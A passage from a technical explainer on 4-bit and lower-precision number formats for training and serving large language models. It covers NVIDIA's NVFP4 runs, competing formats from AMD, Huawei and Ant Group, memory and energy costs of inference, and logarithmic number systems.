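| Accumulators in matrix multiplication | FP32 | Long sums need more precision than their inputs |

Mamba layers, which make up much of these NVIDIA models, replace attention with a fixed-size summary of the earlier text. MXFP8 is the 8-bit version of MXFP4. Training needs FP32 master weights because a typical update is far smaller than the gap between neighboring FP4 values. The optimizer updates the master weights, and the software rounds them to 4 bits again for each multiplication.

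These exceptions limit how much of the computation can use 4-bit numbers. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (Taghian, Peng and colleagues, 2026) calculates that using 4-bit numbers in every linear layer except the embeddings and the output layer would cover 77% of the computation for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 96% for a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts. If 15% of the linear layers stayed in BF16, as in NVIDIA's recipe, the share for Llama 3 would drop to about 65%.

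### NVIDIA's long training runs

NVIDIA tested the recipe by training the 12-billion-parameter model twice on 10 trillion tokens, once in NVFP4 and once in FP8. The loss gap stayed below 1% for the first 80% of training, while the learning rate was constant, then rose to slightly above 1.5% as the learning rate decayed. Both figures are relative to FP8, not BF16.

Benchmark scores were much closer. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The NVFP4 model was 2.3 points ahead on multilingual tasks and almost 3 points behind on coding.

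Benchmarks are too noisy to show that the two models are equally good. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model three times each with the same recipe. Between runs, MMLU-Pro scores differed by about 6% of their value for the larger model and about 10% for the smaller one, while final training losses differed by only 0.06% and 0.03%. The loss gap is therefore a far more sensitive measure, but it doesn't show how much difference a user would notice.

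NVIDIA then trained two much larger models. Nemotron 3 Super has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on 25 trillion tokens. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training Ultra took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, nine times as many as the earlier 12-billion-parameter run.

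Training Ultra a second time in BF16 would have been very expensive, so NVIDIA compared the main run with short BF16 branches. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the team copied the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched each copy to BF16 and trained it on another 74 billion tokens. The average gap between the main run and these branches was below 0.4%.

The true gap to a full BF16 run is probably larger. Each branch started from weights already trained in 4-bit for trillions of tokens, and 74 billion tokens may be too few to recover everything lost. In the branches from 5 and 10 trillion tokens, the gap was still growing, from 0.27% and 0.28% at the start to 0.33% and 0.34% at the end. The third branch ended at only 0.03%, but by then both the 4-bit and the BF16 versions were diverging. None of the branches seems to cover learning rate decay, which is when the gap grew in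 the 12-billion-parameter run.

Agrusa and her co-authors, from NVIDIA, the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and Red Hat, trained full BF16 baselines on 1 trillion tokens. Their "Mosaic" recipe, which combines ideas from several groups, ended with a gap to these baselines of less than 0.81% for the 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts and less than 1.2% for the 8-billion-parameter dense model, in which every token uses all the parameters. The gaps were 0.36 and 0.24 percentage points smaller than with NVIDIA's 2025 recipe, and these differences are far larger than the variation between repeated runs.

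Mosaic changes most of the 2025 recipe. It replaces two-dimensional scaling with ordinary blocks, uses larger Hadamard transforms in both backward multiplications, and replaces stochastic rounding with a method that is also right on average but adds less noise. It also sets the scale of some blocks by mapping the largest number to either 6 or 4, whichever gives the smaller error. For a block with the numbers 12 and 9, mapping 12 to 6 gives a scale of 2 and rounds 9 to 8, while mapping 12 to 4 gives a scale of 3 and keeps 9 exact.

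The high-precision layers were Mosaic's only essential safeguard. When the researchers put every linear layer of the 8-billion-parameter model in NVFP4, training diverged after more than 300 billion tokens.

### Results from outside NVIDIA

NVIDIA sells the chips that run NVFP4, so results from other groups are a useful check. But many of these groups also have products to promote, and several had to emulate the 4-bit arithmetic on chips that don't support it. Emulation reproduces the rounding errors but not the speed of chips that do.

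In *Pretraining Large Language Models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware*, Cim, Arora and colleagues (2026), from AMD and Pennsylvania State University, trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on AMD's MI355X, a chip that runs MXFP4. They measured how many more tokens each version needed to reach the same quality as FP8. Using MXFP4 only in the forward pass took 8–9% more tokens. Also using it for the gradients for the previous layer raised this to 10–11%, and adding the weight gradients raised it to 26–27%.

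With all three multiplications in MXFP4, stochastic rounding and a Hadamard transform with random signs each kept the run from converging. A Hadamard transform without randomness brought the extra tokens back down to 8–9%. This remedy partly contradicts NVIDIA's recipe. Cim and colleagues caution that recipes may not carry over to other models.

Another AMD team got good results with both random methods. In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) emulated MXFP4 on the older MI300X and trained OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open model, GPT-OSS-20B, from scratch. The final loss was 3.3350, which is 0.007 (0.2%) above BF16, but the run covered only about 2 billion tokens. The paper also lists two BF16 results for a related experiment that differ by 0.006, so the gap is barely larger than the noise.

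Huawei developed HiFloat4 for its Ascend chips. In this format, each block of 64 numbers shares an 8-bit scale, and each group of 8 and each group of 4 within the block has an extra bit that can double its scale. The scaling bits add up to 32 per block, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per number, the same as NVFP4. The 4-bit values are evenly spaced, unlike those of the other two formats.

Taghian and colleagues compared all three formats by training three models on 50 billion tokens each. HiFloat4 had the smallest loss gaps, but its lead over NVFP4 was at most 0.14 percentage points, which they say could be chance. They put more emphasis on how few safeguards HiFloat4 needs. On a 1-billion-parameter model, its gap was 1.55% with no safeguards, while MXFP4's was 1.79% with three. NVFP4 training diverged without the format's matrix-wide scale factor, although NVIDIA considers that factor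 part of the format. No Ascend chip can run HiFloat4 directly yet, so the claim that it makes training cheaper is untested.

Ant Group, a Chinese technology company that trains its own language models, also argues for evenly spaced values. The FP4 values are 0.5 apart up to 2, then 1 apart, then 2 apart, so everything between 1.75 and 2.5 rounds to 2. Numbers spread evenly over that interval average 2.125, so rounding shrinks them by 0.125 on average. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this loss compounds from layer to layer. If each of 100 successive multiplications shrank the signal by 0.1%, the signal would end up about 10% smaller.

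The Hadamard transform can make this worse, because it moves more numbers into the middle of the range, where the spacing changes. That may explain why NVIDIA could use it in only one of the three multiplications. Zhao and colleagues' recipe, UFP4, uses evenly spaced values and applies the transform to all three. Compared with a version that uses the standard FP4 values, UFP4 reduced the loss gap from 1.26% to 0.97% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 2.36% to 1.85% for one with 7.9 billion, and from 1.73% to 1.39% for one with 124 billion. The team had also tuned the settings of the standard version. Ant Group doesn't stand to gain from selling a format. Current NVIDIA and AMD chips are designed mainly for the standard values, so using UFP4 at full speed would require new hardware.

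Hu's independent tests, which used real 4-bit arithmetic on NVIDIA chips, support two of NVIDIA's claims. An 8-billion-parameter model ended with a smaller gap in NVFP4 than in MXFP4, and keeping the last four blocks of layers in BF16 reduced the gap further. In NVIDIA's earlier test, its own 8-billion-parameter model needed 36% more tokens in MXFP4 to match NVFP4.

The table gives the final loss gap to a separate BF16 run in each case.

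| Source | Sells AI chips | Model | Tokens | Format | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | Yes | 8B | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | 1.5% |
| | | | | MXFP4 | 2.5% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | Yes (NVIDIA) | 30B mixture of experts | 1 trillion | NVFP4, Mosaic | 0.81% |
| | | 8B | 1 trillion | NVFP4, Mosaic | 1.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes (AMD) | 20B mixture of experts | 2 billion | MXFP4 | 0.2% |
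| Taghian and colleagues | Yes (Huawei) | 8B | 50 billion | HiFloat4 | 0.85% |
| | | | | NVFP4 | 0.99% |
| | | | | MXFP4 | 1.44% |
| Zhao and colleagues | No | 124B mixture of experts | – | UFP4 | 1.39% |
| Hu | No | 8B | 160 billion | NVFP4, last four blocks in BF16 | 0.87% |
| | | | | NVFP4 | 1.34% |
| | | | | MXFP4 | 2.11% |

The models, data and run lengths differ, so small differences between rows mean little. But apart from the very short AMD run, every gap is at least 0.8%, more than twice the figure for Nemotron 3 Ultra. This is another reason to suspect that the BF16 branches understate Ultra's gap. Another possibility is that larger models tolerate 4-bit training better, and the published runs aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

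### Failures that appear late

Short tests don't reliably predict the results of long 4-bit runs. In the Mosaic study, the ranking of the recipes didn't settle until well after 150 billion tokens, and recipes that ended up worse often looked better at first. Zhao and colleagues found that, with standard FP4 values, adding the Hadamard transform to the multiplication that sends gradients back through the layers made no difference early on but raised the loss later.

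Tests on small models can be misleading in the same way. The random signs in the Hadamard transform made no noticeable difference to NVIDIA's 1.2-billion-parameter model but improved the 12-billion-parameter one. The accuracy of single multiplications doesn't reliably predict how well training will work either. When Wang and colleagues tried a different way of computing gradients, this accuracy improved slightly, but the final loss rose from 3.39 to 3.59.

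Loss gaps also tend to widen when the learning rate decays, as happened in NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter run and in both Mosaic models. One likely reason is that the weights should be settling into precise values at this stage, which 4-bit numbers can't represent. A scaled weight of 1.249 rounds to 1, while 1.251 rounds to 1.5, so a tiny update can make the rounded weight jump by 0.5, and the next update can make it jump back.

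Wang and colleagues reduced this flickering by checking the weights every 200 steps. If a weight's rounded value had moved more than four times as far as its master copy, they set the master copy to the rounded value, which lies away from the boundary. This halved the remaining loss gap.

NVIDIA reduces the gap in loss by finishing training in higher precision. When its researchers switched the 12-billion-parameter model to BF16 for the last 18% of training, the loss matched the FP8 baseline. Switching only the forward pass reduced the gap from 1.5% to 0.5%, with 6% of all the computation in BF16. Such a switch would keep most of the benefit of 4-bit arithmetic, but the result comes from a single model.

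Divergence wastes the most compute of any failure that appears late in training. The Mosaic run with every linear layer in 4 bits looked stable for 300 billion tokens before it diverged, and many research runs are shorter than that. Taghian and colleagues' runs had almost every linear layer in 4 bits but ended at 50 billion tokens. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (Hu, Luschi and Balanca, 2026) turns the sign bit of NVFP4's scales, which is unused because scales are never negative, into a fifth exponent bit. This raises the largest scale from 448 to 61,440. The paper's emulated 8-billion-parameter run needed no Hadamard transform and no BF16 layers at the end of the network, and it finished with a lower loss than NVIDIA's recipe. The run stopped at 189 billion tokens, too early to show whether the wider scales would prevent a divergence like Mosaic's.

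Some damage builds up without a visible jump in the loss. By the end of Nemotron 3 Super's training, the gradients of 7% of its parameters were exactly zero. In a smaller model, NVIDIA found about three times as many zero gradients with NVFP4 as with BF16 after 1 trillion tokens. Switching the NVFP4 version to BF16 returned the number to normal. The BF16 version had many tiny gradients, which suggests that 4-bit rounding turned such gradients into zeros.

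Nemotron 3 Ultra diverged twice during training, first at about 8 trillion tokens, after the engineers had started adding up the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32 to reduce traffic between chips. BF16 has only 7 mantissa bits, so gradients that were very small compared with the running total were lost to rounding. The engineers fixed the problem by going back to an earlier copy of the model and to FP32 sums, so the cause was the accumulation and not the 4-bit multiplications.

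NVIDIA never found the cause of the second divergence, at about 16 trillion tokens. Switching everything to BF16 didn't stop it, which suggests that 4-bit arithmetic wasn't the immediate cause, though the earlier 4-bit training may already have left the weights fragile. The team went back to 15 trillion tokens, started lowering the learning rate early and ended the run at 20 trillion.

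## Running trained models with four bits or fewer

Running a trained model, or inference, tolerates short numbers better than training does, because there are no gradients to protect or tiny updates to add up, and the software can round each weight once, in advance. The savings also come from a different source, because decode is mainly limited by memory speed. Shorter numbers mean fewer bytes to fetch, which helps even if the arithmetic is no more efficient.

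### How many bytes one token takes

A dense model with 32 billion parameters has 64 gigabytes of weights at 16 bits each. To serve a single user, the chip has to read every weight once per token. One B200 can read about 8 terabytes per second, so each pass through the weights takes 8 milliseconds, which limits the speed to 125 tokens per second. With 8, 4 and 2 bits per weight, the limit rises to 250, 500 and 1,000 tokens per second, ignoring the scale factors.

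The chip also has to read the KV cache, which holds numbers called keys and values for every earlier token so that attention doesn't have to recompute them. Suppose the model has 64 layers and stores 2,048 such numbers per layer and token, in 16 bits. Each token of context then takes 64 × 2,048 × 2 bytes, or about 0.26 megabytes. Since the users in a batch share only the weights, the total is

bytes per token = weight bytes / users + context length × 0.26 megabytes

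| Weight width | One user, 1,000 tokens of context (GB) | 32 users, 1,000 tokens each (GB) | 32 users, 8,000 tokens each (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 64.3 | 2.26 | 4.10 |
| 8 bits | 32.3 | 1.26 | 3.10 |
| 4 bits | 16.3 | 0.76 | 2.60 |
| 2 bits | 8.3 | 0.51 | 2.35 |

Going from 16-bit to 4-bit weights cuts the data the chip reads fourfold for the single user but only 1.6-fold for the 32 users with long contexts. Going to 2 bits reduces it by only another 10% for those 32 users, because at 4 bits the cache already accounts for four fifths of the data read. Storing the cache in 8 bits would help them much more, cutting the data read with 4-bit weights from 2.60 to 1.55 GB.

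With enough users, arithmetic becomes the limit on speed. The B200 can do 560 FP8 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, and each weight needs two operations per user, so reading 8-bit weights and computing with them take equally long at about 280 users. If the weights are in 4 bits but the chip still multiplies in FP8, the two take equally long at about 140 users. Beyond that, shortening the weights further doesn't increase speed unless the arithmetic also gets faster.

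Mixture-of-experts models remain limited by memory at larger batch sizes than dense models do. A large batch uses nearly all the experts, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, so the chips read all 550 billion of that model's parameters but compute with only 55 billion per token. Arithmetic therefore becomes the limit at a batch size about ten times larger.

Memory also limits how many users a chip can serve at once. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 3 32B, which is the same size as the model in the example, on one B200. The chip could handle 512 chats at once, with answers averaging about 630 tokens, but only 128 reasoning problems, with answers averaging about 7,000. Energy per token rose from 0.15 joules for the chats to 0.31 for the reasoning problems, partly because the batch was smaller and partly because generating each token required reading more context.

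### Rounding after training or during it

Post-training quantization runs sample text through a trained model to measure how large the activations get, chooses the scale factors, and then rounds the weights. This takes little compute. NVIDIA quantized all of Nemotron 3 Ultra in about 45 minutes on 16 B300 chips.

Trained models work well down to somewhere between 4 and 5 bits per weight. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) compares versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 made with llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. The version with about 4.7 bits per weight was 71% smaller than the original and lost 0.4% of its average score. The loss was 2.0% at 4.0 bits and 5.7% at 3.6 bits. Going from 4.7 to 3.6 bits saves about a fifth of the memory but makes the loss 13 times as large. llama.cpp labels both of the smaller versions "Q3", so their file names can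 be misleading about the number of bits per weight.

Quantization-aware training lets the model adapt to the rounding. As in 4-bit training, the software keeps a precise master copy of each weight and uses the rounded value in the forward pass. A small change in the master copy usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the true gradient is almost always zero. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, which skips the rounding step in the backward pass and applies the gradient directly to the master copy. Small updates can then add up until the rounded value changes.

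In *StableQAT* (2026), this kind of training produced 4-bit versions of 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models that scored higher than the 16-bit originals. Some of that improvement probably comes from the extra training rather than the rounding. ParetoQ, an earlier comparison summarised in *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026), got better results by spending about 90% of the training budget in full precision and only then switching to low-bit weights.

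Several developers of large open models now release them in 4 bits after such training. The table draws on OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), DeepSeek (2026), and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's model cards for *Kimi K2 Thinking* and *Kimi K3*.

| Model | Parameters (active) | 4-bit format of the weights | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion (5.1 billion) | MXFP4 | Not quantized |
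| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion (32 billion) | INT4 | Not quantized |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | MXFP4 | 8 bits |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | MXFP4 | 8 bits |

gpt-oss, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V4 store only their expert weights in 4 bits. Experts hold most of the parameters (more than 90% in gpt-oss), so this is enough to fit gpt-oss-120b on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory.

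Moonshot says it uses the extra training because reasoning models generate very long answers, and it found that quantizing these models often reduces performance substantially. Reinforcement learning is another reason. In this stage, the model generates many answers and learns from those that score well, so inference uses much of the compute. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a model that generates these answers with MXFP4 weights to save time. Its developers apply the same rounding in the learning step so that both steps use nearly the same model.

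### Weights, activations and stored context

Weight-only quantization reduces memory use and traffic on almost any chip, because the chip can unpack the weights and multiply in a format it supports. Quantizing activations as well makes the arithmetic faster, but only on chips with circuits that multiply in the quantized format. *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that FP4 was usable only for storage until recently. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, can also multiply FP4 numbers. The older Ampere generation can multiply 4-bit integers but not FP4 numbers, and the Hopper generation in between, which includes the H100, has circuits for neither. *INT4 vs FP4* suggests that Moonshot chose INT4 for Kimi K2 Thinking because US export controls had left the company and its customers with these older chips.

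Activations are harder to round than weights because they contain larger outliers and differ for every input, so the chip has to compute their scale factors while it runs. *ReQAT* (2026) traces much of the damage in MXFP4 to one layer in each block, the down-projection. Leaving that layer unquantized reduced the training loss substantially, and mixing its inputs with a Hadamard transform worked almost as well. NVFP4 didn't need the transform because its scale factors are finer.

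DeepSeek-V4 shows what is gained by using 4 bits for weights but not activations. During training, the software rounds the expert weights to MXFP4 and then converts them to FP8. The conversion loses nothing because MXFP4 scales are powers of two, so multiplying by a scale changes only a number's exponent, and FP8 has two more exponent bits than FP4 to hold the result. Information would be lost if the scales of neighbouring blocks differed too much, but DeepSeek checked that they don't. DeepSeek could therefore reuse its FP8 training software unchanged.

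When the finished model runs, the chip reads about half as many bytes for the experts as it would with FP8 weights. Its peak speed stays the same, because today's chips multiply FP4 by FP8 no faster than FP8 by FP8. DeepSeek estimates that future hardware could be a third more efficient at this mixed multiplication, which matches the ratio of input bits (16 for a pair of FP8 numbers, 12 for a mixed pair). Saving memory is still worthwhile by itself, because the speed at which the chip can read expert weights matters most when few users share the chip, according to LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0*.

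One component of DeepSeek-V4, the indexer, uses 4-bit arithmetic throughout. It selects the earlier tokens that attention will read. The chip stores, loads and multiplies the indexer's numbers in FP4, which saves memory and computation when the context is long.

Running Nemotron 3 Ultra on Hopper chips tests whether memory or arithmetic matters more. NVIDIA found that the 4-bit version matched or beat the 8-bit version at every relevant speed, even though its weights have to be unpacked and multiplied in BF16, which an H100 does at half the speed of FP8. The 8-bit version takes up about 540 of the 640 gibibytes on an eight-chip server, leaving roughly 10 per chip for the cache and everything else. The 4-bit version leaves about 40 per chip, enough for much larger batches.

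Converting the 4-bit weights to FP8 could combine both advantages, but it fails for NVFP4 because the format's FP8 scale factors give the weights a wider range than FP8 can hold. Converting to BF16 first avoids the problem but adds a step to every multiplication, and NVIDIA decided against it.

The KV cache is fairly safe to round, since each entry is rounded only once, and NVIDIA keeps Ultra's in FP8. A Mamba layer stores context in a summary that changes with every token, so rounding errors can build up over a long answer, as they can in training. In tests on Nemotron 3 Super, ordinary rounding of this summary to 16 bits lowered accuracy by 1.1% and made answers 10% longer, while ordinary rounding to FP8 lowered accuracy by 4.7% and made answers 25% longer. Stochastic rounding, which is right on average, removed nearly all the damage at 16 bits. With 8-bit integers, it left accuracy intact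 and made answers only 1.3% longer.

### Nemotron 3 Ultra in BF16 and NVFP4

The NVFP4 version of Ultra mixes number formats. Most experts are in NVFP4. The experts that process every token and the large matrices of the Mamba layers are in FP8, and the attention layers stay in BF16. The weights average 5.03 bits each, and the file shrinks from 1,121 to 352 GB, a factor of 3.2. NVIDIA tested both versions on the same benchmarks.

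| Benchmark | What it tests | BF16 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 87.0 | 87.9 |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 81.7 | 82.3 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 65.4 | 65.5 |
| RULER | Using a context of 1 million tokens | 94.7 | 94.0 |
| GDPVal | Workplace tasks | 46.7 | 47.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 71.9 | 69.7 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Working on a command line | 56.4 | 53.9 |
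| BrowseComp | Finding information on the web | 44.4 | 41.4 |
| TauBench banking | Customer service with software tools | 22.6 | 19.2 |
| OmniScience | Avoiding made-up answers | 78.7 | 75.5 |

Scores barely fall on single questions but drop two or three points on several tasks that take many steps. This could be because small errors add up over many actions, but GDPVal also involves long tasks and its score rose. NVIDIA also ran the two versions on different releases of the serving software, which may have affected the scores. Ultra may be unusually easy to quantize, since NVIDIA had pre-trained it with 4-bit arithmetic.

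The 4-bit version's answers were also 4% to 9% longer than the BF16 version's in a separate comparison on five benchmarks. Benchmark scores don't measure this extra length, but the operator pays for every token. If a 4-bit model produces tokens twice as fast but needs 5% more of them, it completes answers 1.9 times as fast.

Performance on long documents can also fall while the average score across benchmarks barely changes. NVIDIA tried several mixtures of formats on an earlier copy of Ultra. Going from 5.03 to 4.85 bits lowered the score on AA-LCR, a long-document benchmark, by 2.4 points but left most other scores within the noise. With the 6-or-4 scaling that NVIDIA chose for the final model, which Mosaic also uses, the median score was 98.5% of the BF16 result at 5.03 bits but only 84.7% at 4.85 bits.

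Evidence is lacking for less common languages. NVIDIA ran two multilingual benchmarks on the BF16 version but left both out of the comparison with NVFP4. Quantization could plausibly do more harm in these languages, because the sample text used to choose the scale factors may contain little of them.

*Launch-Bound and Substitutable* (2026) describes a further risk for mixtures of experts. These models score the experts to choose which ones process each token. Rounding changes the scores slightly, which usually makes no difference, but it can swap one expert for another when their scores are nearly tied.

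### Below four bits

At 2 bits, a weight can take only four values, and simple rounding loses too much accuracy. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) gets better results with vector quantization, which replaces each group of weights with the closest match from a table of patterns, followed by some extra training. On question answering, its 2-bit models kept about 90% of their BF16 scores. Microsoft's small model Phi-4-mini, for example, dropped from 71.0 to 63.8. The models differed much more on tasks such as reasoning and writing code, which require longer answers. Phi-4-mini kept only 51% of its score on these tasks, while a Llama model kept 62% and a Qwen mixture of experts kept all of its score.

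Rounding activations to 2 bits as well as weights makes a model's predictions even worse. *Bit-by-Bit* (2026) measures this by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 had a perplexity of 11.0 on Wikipedia text with 2-bit weights alone, and 13.9 with 2-bit activations too.

Comparing a 2-bit model with its own 16-bit original overstates its advantage, because the same memory could hold a 4-bit model with half as many parameters. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) compares Llama models at equal total bits and finds that 4-bit versions generally do better than 2-bit ones, even after quantization-aware training. *LiftQuant* (2026) reports better results at low widths. Its method can compress a model to any bit width, including fractional ones, and for a given amount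 of memory its models roughly match hypothetical 4-bit models that lose no accuracy. By that measure, a 70-billion-parameter model in 2 bits would be about as good as a 35-billion-parameter model in 4 bits. But it would need twice as many multiplications per token, so it would still be slower at reading long prompts, where arithmetic limits speed.

Training a model with weights of very few bits from the start may work better than compressing it later. The best-known approach, BitNet, allows only the weights −1, 0 and +1. Each weight carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information, which gives the main version, BitNet b1.58, its name. Multiplying by such a weight means adding the input, subtracting it or skipping it, so a chip built for the purpose would need no multipliers for this step.

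Current chips can't exploit that. FP4 is the shortest format for which NVIDIA lists a peak rate on the B200, the B300 and Rubin. The speech recognition model in *VibeVoice-ASR-BitNet Technical Report* (2026) stores each ternary weight in 2 bits, which cuts weight traffic to an eighth of the 16-bit level, but the processor then unpacks the weights to 8-bit integers and multiplies as usual. The layers that turn words into numbers and back are stored in 6 bits, because ternary weights degraded quality too much there.

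The ternary models are also small. Researchers trained the Spectra family from scratch at sizes up to 3.9 billion parameters and found that these models gain more from additional data than from additional size. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026) cites two newer models: BitNet b1.58 2B4T, with 2 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, and Maple, with 20 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active. Kimi K3 has 140 times as many parameters as Maple, so nobody yet knows whether ternary weights work at the scale of the leading models.

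Even 1-bit weights can be attractive on phones. The model card *Bonsai 8B mlx 1bit* compares an 8-billion-parameter 1-bit model with a 4-bit baseline on an iPhone 17 Pro Max. The 1-bit model generated text 3.1 times as fast and used 2.1 times less energy per token. It processed prompts only 1.08 times as fast, as one would expect if smaller weights reduce memory traffic but not arithmetic. These figures come from the model's maker. A fairer comparison would be with a 2-billion-parameter 4-bit model, which would read about as many bytes per token as the 1-bit model and do a quarter of the arithmetic.

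### When fewer bits save energy

Lower precision doesn't always save energy. Chung and colleagues measured models on H100 and B200 chips in BF16 and FP8, and whether FP8 used less energy depended on the batch size.

| Batch size | Cases in which FP8 used less energy | Change in energy per token | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0 of 7 | +13% to +56% | +30% |
| 17–64 | 6 of 13 | −12% to +32% | +1% |
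| 65–256 | 11 of 12 | −29% to 0% | −11% |

FP8 needs extra steps to scale and convert numbers, and with small batches these steps use more energy than the shorter numbers save. The faster FP8 circuits are also idle more of the time. Even with the largest batches, the median energy saving is 11%, which is only a 1.12-fold gain in efficiency, although FP8 doubles the chip's peak rate. The figures exclude Qwen 3 Coder, a large model for which a limitation of the serving software made FP8 worse at every batch size. They also don't cover 4-bit arithmetic, which needs more scaling than FP8 but saves more traffic.

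Poor software can cancel the benefit. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen mixture-of-experts model on one H100 produced about 145 tokens per second in BF16 and 155 in FP8, but only 31 in INT4, because the serving program's code for INT4 worked badly. The INT4 version needed less than a third of the memory that the BF16 version did.

Saving memory can also save energy indirectly, by making room for larger batches of requests. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches can cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five, which is more than any of the FP8 results. In one of their tests, a single GPU running gpt-oss-120b had room for only 64 requests at a time, while two GPUs had room for 2,048 and used less energy per token despite the extra chip.

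Power measurements confirm that arithmetic is a small part of decode. Fraunhofer IIS's *Rethinking the Energy Bill of Large Language Model Inference* reports that an H200, a Hopper chip rated at 700 watts, drew only 137 to 290 watts during decode, and that its computing cores spent more than 88% of the time waiting for memory. Running the cores at a lower clock speed saved up to 32% of the energy and reduced decode speed by less than 1%.

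## Logarithmic number systems

Shorter numbers make multipliers smaller, whereas a logarithmic number system replaces them with adders. It stores each number as

sign × 2^(k/γ)

where k is an integer and γ, the base factor, sets how close together the values lie. With γ = 1, the format can represent only powers of two. With γ = 8, each value is 2^(1/8) ≈ 1.09 times the one below it. An 8-bit version has a sign bit and seven bits for k, which runs from 0 to 127, so with γ = 8 the largest value is about 60,000 times the smallest. As in block scaling, groups of numbers can share a scale factor. Zero has no logarithm, so some designs add a flag bit for it and others use the smallest value instead.

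Multiplication is easy because 2^(a/γ) × 2^(b/γ) = 2^((a+b)/γ), so the hardware adds the integers a and b and combines the signs. In Horowitz's 45 nm figures, adding two 8-bit integers takes about a seventh as much energy as multiplying them.

### Why addition is the hard part

A dot product also needs the logarithm of a sum. For two positive numbers x and y, with x the larger,

log₂(x + y) = log₂ x + log₂(1 + 2^(−d)), where d = log₂ x − log₂ y

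To add 8 and 2, for example, the hardware starts from their logarithms, 3 and 1, so d is 2. The correction is log₂ 1.25 ≈ 0.32, and the result, 3.32, is the logarithm of 10. If the numbers have opposite signs, the plus sign inside the logarithm becomes a minus, and the correction approaches minus infinity as their magnitudes get closer. The hardware would need such a correction for every term.

The standard remedy is to multiply using logarithms and add using ordinary integers. Converting each product to an integer separately would use up much of the saving, but products can share most of the conversion work. The table shows a dot product of two four-number vectors with γ = 4.

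| Term | k in first vector | k in second vector | Sum of the k's | Quotient and remainder (÷ 4) | 1 shifted by the quotient | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 11 | 2 and 3 | 4 | + |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 1 and 3 | 2 | − |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 2 and 1 | 4 | + |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 13 | 3 and 1 | 8 | + |

The hardware goes through these steps:

1. Add the two k's of each term.
2. Split the sum into a quotient and a remainder. This takes no arithmetic if γ is a power of two. In binary, 11 is 1011, whose first two bits are the quotient (2) and whose last two are the remainder (3).
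3. Shift a 1 to the left by the quotient, which gives a power of two.
4. Add up the terms that have the same remainder. Here, remainder 3 gives 4 − 2 = 2, and remainder 1 gives 4 + 8 = 12.
5. Multiply each of these totals by 2^(remainder/γ), a constant from a small table, and add the results. This gives 2 × 1.682 + 12 × 1.189 = 17.63.

The method gives the same answer as multiplying the original numbers one by one, but it needs at most γ multiplications by constants, however many terms it sums first. The total is an ordinary number, so the hardware must convert it back to a logarithm for the next layer, but only once per dot product.

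### How large the rounding error is

Rounding k to the nearest integer changes it by at most ½, so it changes the stored number by at most a factor of 2^(1/(2γ)). This factor is 1.044 for γ = 8 and 1.091 for γ = 4, so the worst-case relative errors are about 4% and 9% for both large and small numbers.

Dally compares three 4-bit formats without a sign bit and finds worst-case errors of 9% for logarithms, 13% for floating point and 33% for integers. The integer error occurs at 1.5, which is 0.5 from both 1 and 2, and 0.5/1.5 is 33%. Floating point with two mantissa bits has its largest error at numbers like 1.125, halfway between 1 and 1.25. Calculated the same way, that error is 0.125/1.125, or 11%. Dally's 13% seems to come from dividing by 1 instead. The worst-case error for logarithms is therefore about two percentage points lower than for floating point.

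Worst-case relative error also overstates how inaccurate integers are. Their error reaches 33% only for the smallest numbers, which add little to a sum. Between 12 and 13, a 4-bit integer is off by at most 4%, while the logarithmic format can still be off by 9%.

### Training with logarithmic weights

Ordinary gradient descent works poorly with logarithmic weights because its update doesn't scale with the weight, while the gaps between representable values do. Large weights can therefore stop changing during training. Suppose γ = 8 and the update is 0.01. Near 0.1 the values are about 0.009 apart, so the weight moves by one step, but near 1 they are about 0.09 apart, so the weight rounds back to its old value.

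An optimizer called Madam changes each weight by a percentage instead of a fixed amount. On a logarithmic scale this is a subtraction:

new log₂|w| = old log₂|w| − η × g* × sign(w)

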